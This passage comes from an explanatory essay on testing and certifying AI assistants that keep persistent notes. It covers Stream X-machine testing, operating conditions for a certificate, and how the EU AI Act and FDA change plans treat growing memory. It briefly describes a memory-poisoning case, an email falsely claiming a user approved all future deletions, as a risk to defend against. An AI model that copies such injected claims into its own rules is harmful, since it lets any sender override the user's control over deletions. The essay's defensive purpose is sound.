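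An entry can pass a check of its form and still be false. If the assistant misreads an email and changes the deletion rule from "ask" to "do not ask", the new entry passes. Fixed forms let the examiner test how the assistant behaves with each setting, but someone still has to control who can change the settings.

### Testing the memory functions separately

Stream X-machines extend Chow's method to programs in which stored data affects the order of operations. Gilbert Laycock introduced them in 1993, building on Samuel Eilenberg's X-machines of the 1970s. Mike Holcombe and Florentin Ipate developed a theory of complete testing for them.

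A Stream X-machine has a small set of control states and a separate memory. Each transition between control states runs a processing function:

**memory and input → output and new memory**

The examiner checks each function separately, by testing it or proving it correct. The examiner then uses the W-method to test how the program combines the functions, treating each function's name as a single input regardless of the data the function handles.

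Suppose an ordinary program collects the emails that the assistant wants to delete. It has two control states, "collecting" and "confirming", and four functions:

| Function | Control state | Effect on the list | Next control state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Collecting | Adds an email | Collecting |
| Ask | Collecting | Shows the list to the user | Confirming |
| Confirm | Confirming | Deletes the listed emails and empties the list | Collecting |
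| Cancel | Confirming | Empties the list | Collecting |

The program refuses to add an email while it waits for confirmation, so the examiner can tell the two states apart by trying to add one. If a fault cannot add control states, the W-method needs at most 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 tests. If a fault can add one control state, it needs at most 2 × 21 × 1 = 42. Both limits are the same whether the list can hold ten emails or a million.

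The design has to meet four conditions:

- The specification has no two control states that behave alike.
- For any memory and input, at most one function can run.
- Each function can run on at least one input, whatever the memory contains. If "ask" normally refuses an empty list, the designer adds a special test input that runs it anyway.
- The output shows which function ran. If "confirm" and "cancel" both reply "done", the designer has to give them different replies, at least during testing.

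The special inputs also help the examiner reach distant states quickly. For example, the examiner can test whether a program behaves differently once its list is full without first adding a million emails. The real program must also be a machine of the same kind, built from the functions the examiner checked, and the examiner still needs a limit on the program's extra control states.

Engineers have used this method on systems with hundreds of thousands of states and millions of transitions. But the method moves the problem of large memory into the functions instead of removing it. Suppose "confirm" deletes one email too many when the list holds exactly 1,000. The ten tests would probably miss this error, so whoever checks the function has to find it. Finding it is realistic if the code treats each email the same way and is short enough to prove correct.

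A language model does not divide into such functions, because one network reads all the notes and determines the next action. So the method is useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the deletion list, the gate and the program that stores the notes.

### The conditions printed on a certificate

Whichever limits the designer chooses, the evidence applies only while they hold. A certificate for the office assistant could include these operating conditions:

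| Condition | Example | How an inspector can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory version | The model, the starting notes, and the programs that write, search and summarise notes | Compare version numbers and checksums with those on the certificate |
| Maximum accumulated history | 2,000 interactions, six months or 500 kilobytes since the last reset, whichever comes first | Read a counter that the assistant cannot change |
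| Permitted writers | The user may set rules; the assistant may record tasks; text from incoming email may enter only as a marked quotation | Read a log of every change and its source |
| Events that require new tests | A new model, tool or summarising method; notes imported from another assistant; a new group of users; a reported failure | Compare the log of changes with the list of tests |

Separate software should count the assistant's history and enforce the limit, which gives the operator the equivalent of the 787's maintenance log. When the assistant reaches the limit, that software can reset the notes or switch off the functions that the certificate covers. Making the notes read-only prevents further changes, but the certificate then has to cover continued use with the full file.

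Replacing the model while keeping the notes needs particular care because the new model may have passed its tests with notes that it wrote itself. Those tests don't show how it will read the old model's notes, and neither does any success the old model had with them. Before the switch, the examiner can restore saved snapshots from the old version and run the new model on them.

The list of permitted writers matters for cases like the email claiming that Dana has approved all future deletions. If the assistant can copy that claim into its rules, anyone who can email it is in effect a permitted writer.

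### Continued learning under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets conditions of this kind for systems it classifies as high-risk. That class would generally include an assistant that ranks job applicants, but usually not one that only sorts office email.

The European Union postponed the main requirements in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product law. Article 43, on conformity assessment, is in a part of the Act that the postponement does not mention, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. Article 43 will have little effect before the later dates, because the assessment checks the postponed requirements.

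Systems already on the market by those dates must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Notes that grow in ordinary use do not seem to be a design change, so an older assistant could apparently keep accumulating them without an assessment.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This requirement would cover an assistant whose behaviour worsens as its notes grow, even if its weights never change. Developers of systems that "continue to learn" after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and deal with any such feedback loops that remain.

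An assistant's notes create this kind of feedback loop because what it writes becomes a later input. But the Act does not define continued learning, and its wording alone does not settle whether writing notes counts. It defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which supports the narrow reading that only changes to the weights count as learning. The concern with feedback loops supports a broader reading that includes notes.

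Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. As Osborne Clarke reproduce the definition in Article 3, a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Applied to accumulated memory, this suggests the following results:

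| What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The notes grow within a limit that the provider described and tested | Not a substantial modification, because the provider foresaw it |
| The notes grow past that limit, and the system no longer meets a requirement | Unclear, because it depends on whether growing notes count as a change to the system |
| The provider makes an unplanned change to the summarising program, and this affects compliance | A substantial modification |
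| A company rewrites the starting notes of an ordinary office assistant so that it ranks job applicants | A change of purpose that can make the company legally responsible as the provider |

Article 12 supports the view that the second case could qualify. It requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, which suggests that such a modification can arise during use as well as through an update. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which may clarify the point.

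The Act limits certificates by calendar time. A certificate from an outside body lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for systems covered by product law, and the provider can have it extended after a reassessment. An assistant that receives 50 requests on each of 250 working days a year would handle 50,000 in four years, more than 12 times the length of the longest artificial streams in the snapshot experiments. An examiner would therefore need to set a separate limit on accumulated history.

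### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval in advance for some changes to AI-enabled medical devices. Its guidance would not apply to the office assistant, but it could apply to an assistant that keeps notes on patients and recommends doses.

The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA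 Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The December 2024 version replaced a 2023 draft that was largely consistent with it, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024).

A retrained model fits this arrangement well because the manufacturer can validate it before release. Notes that accumulate separately in every clinic fit it poorly because nobody develops or validates each entry before the device uses it. The FDA's summary of the guidance does not mention accumulated memory, so a manufacturer would need to ask the FDA whether growing notes count as a modification or as part of the device's normal operation.

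The manufacturer could avoid relying on either answer by describing the memory and its limit in the original application. If the first tests cover 2,000 interactions, the device would stop or reset at that point. The change plan could then propose raising the limit to 4,000 and specify which snapshot tests the new version must pass before any clinic receives it.
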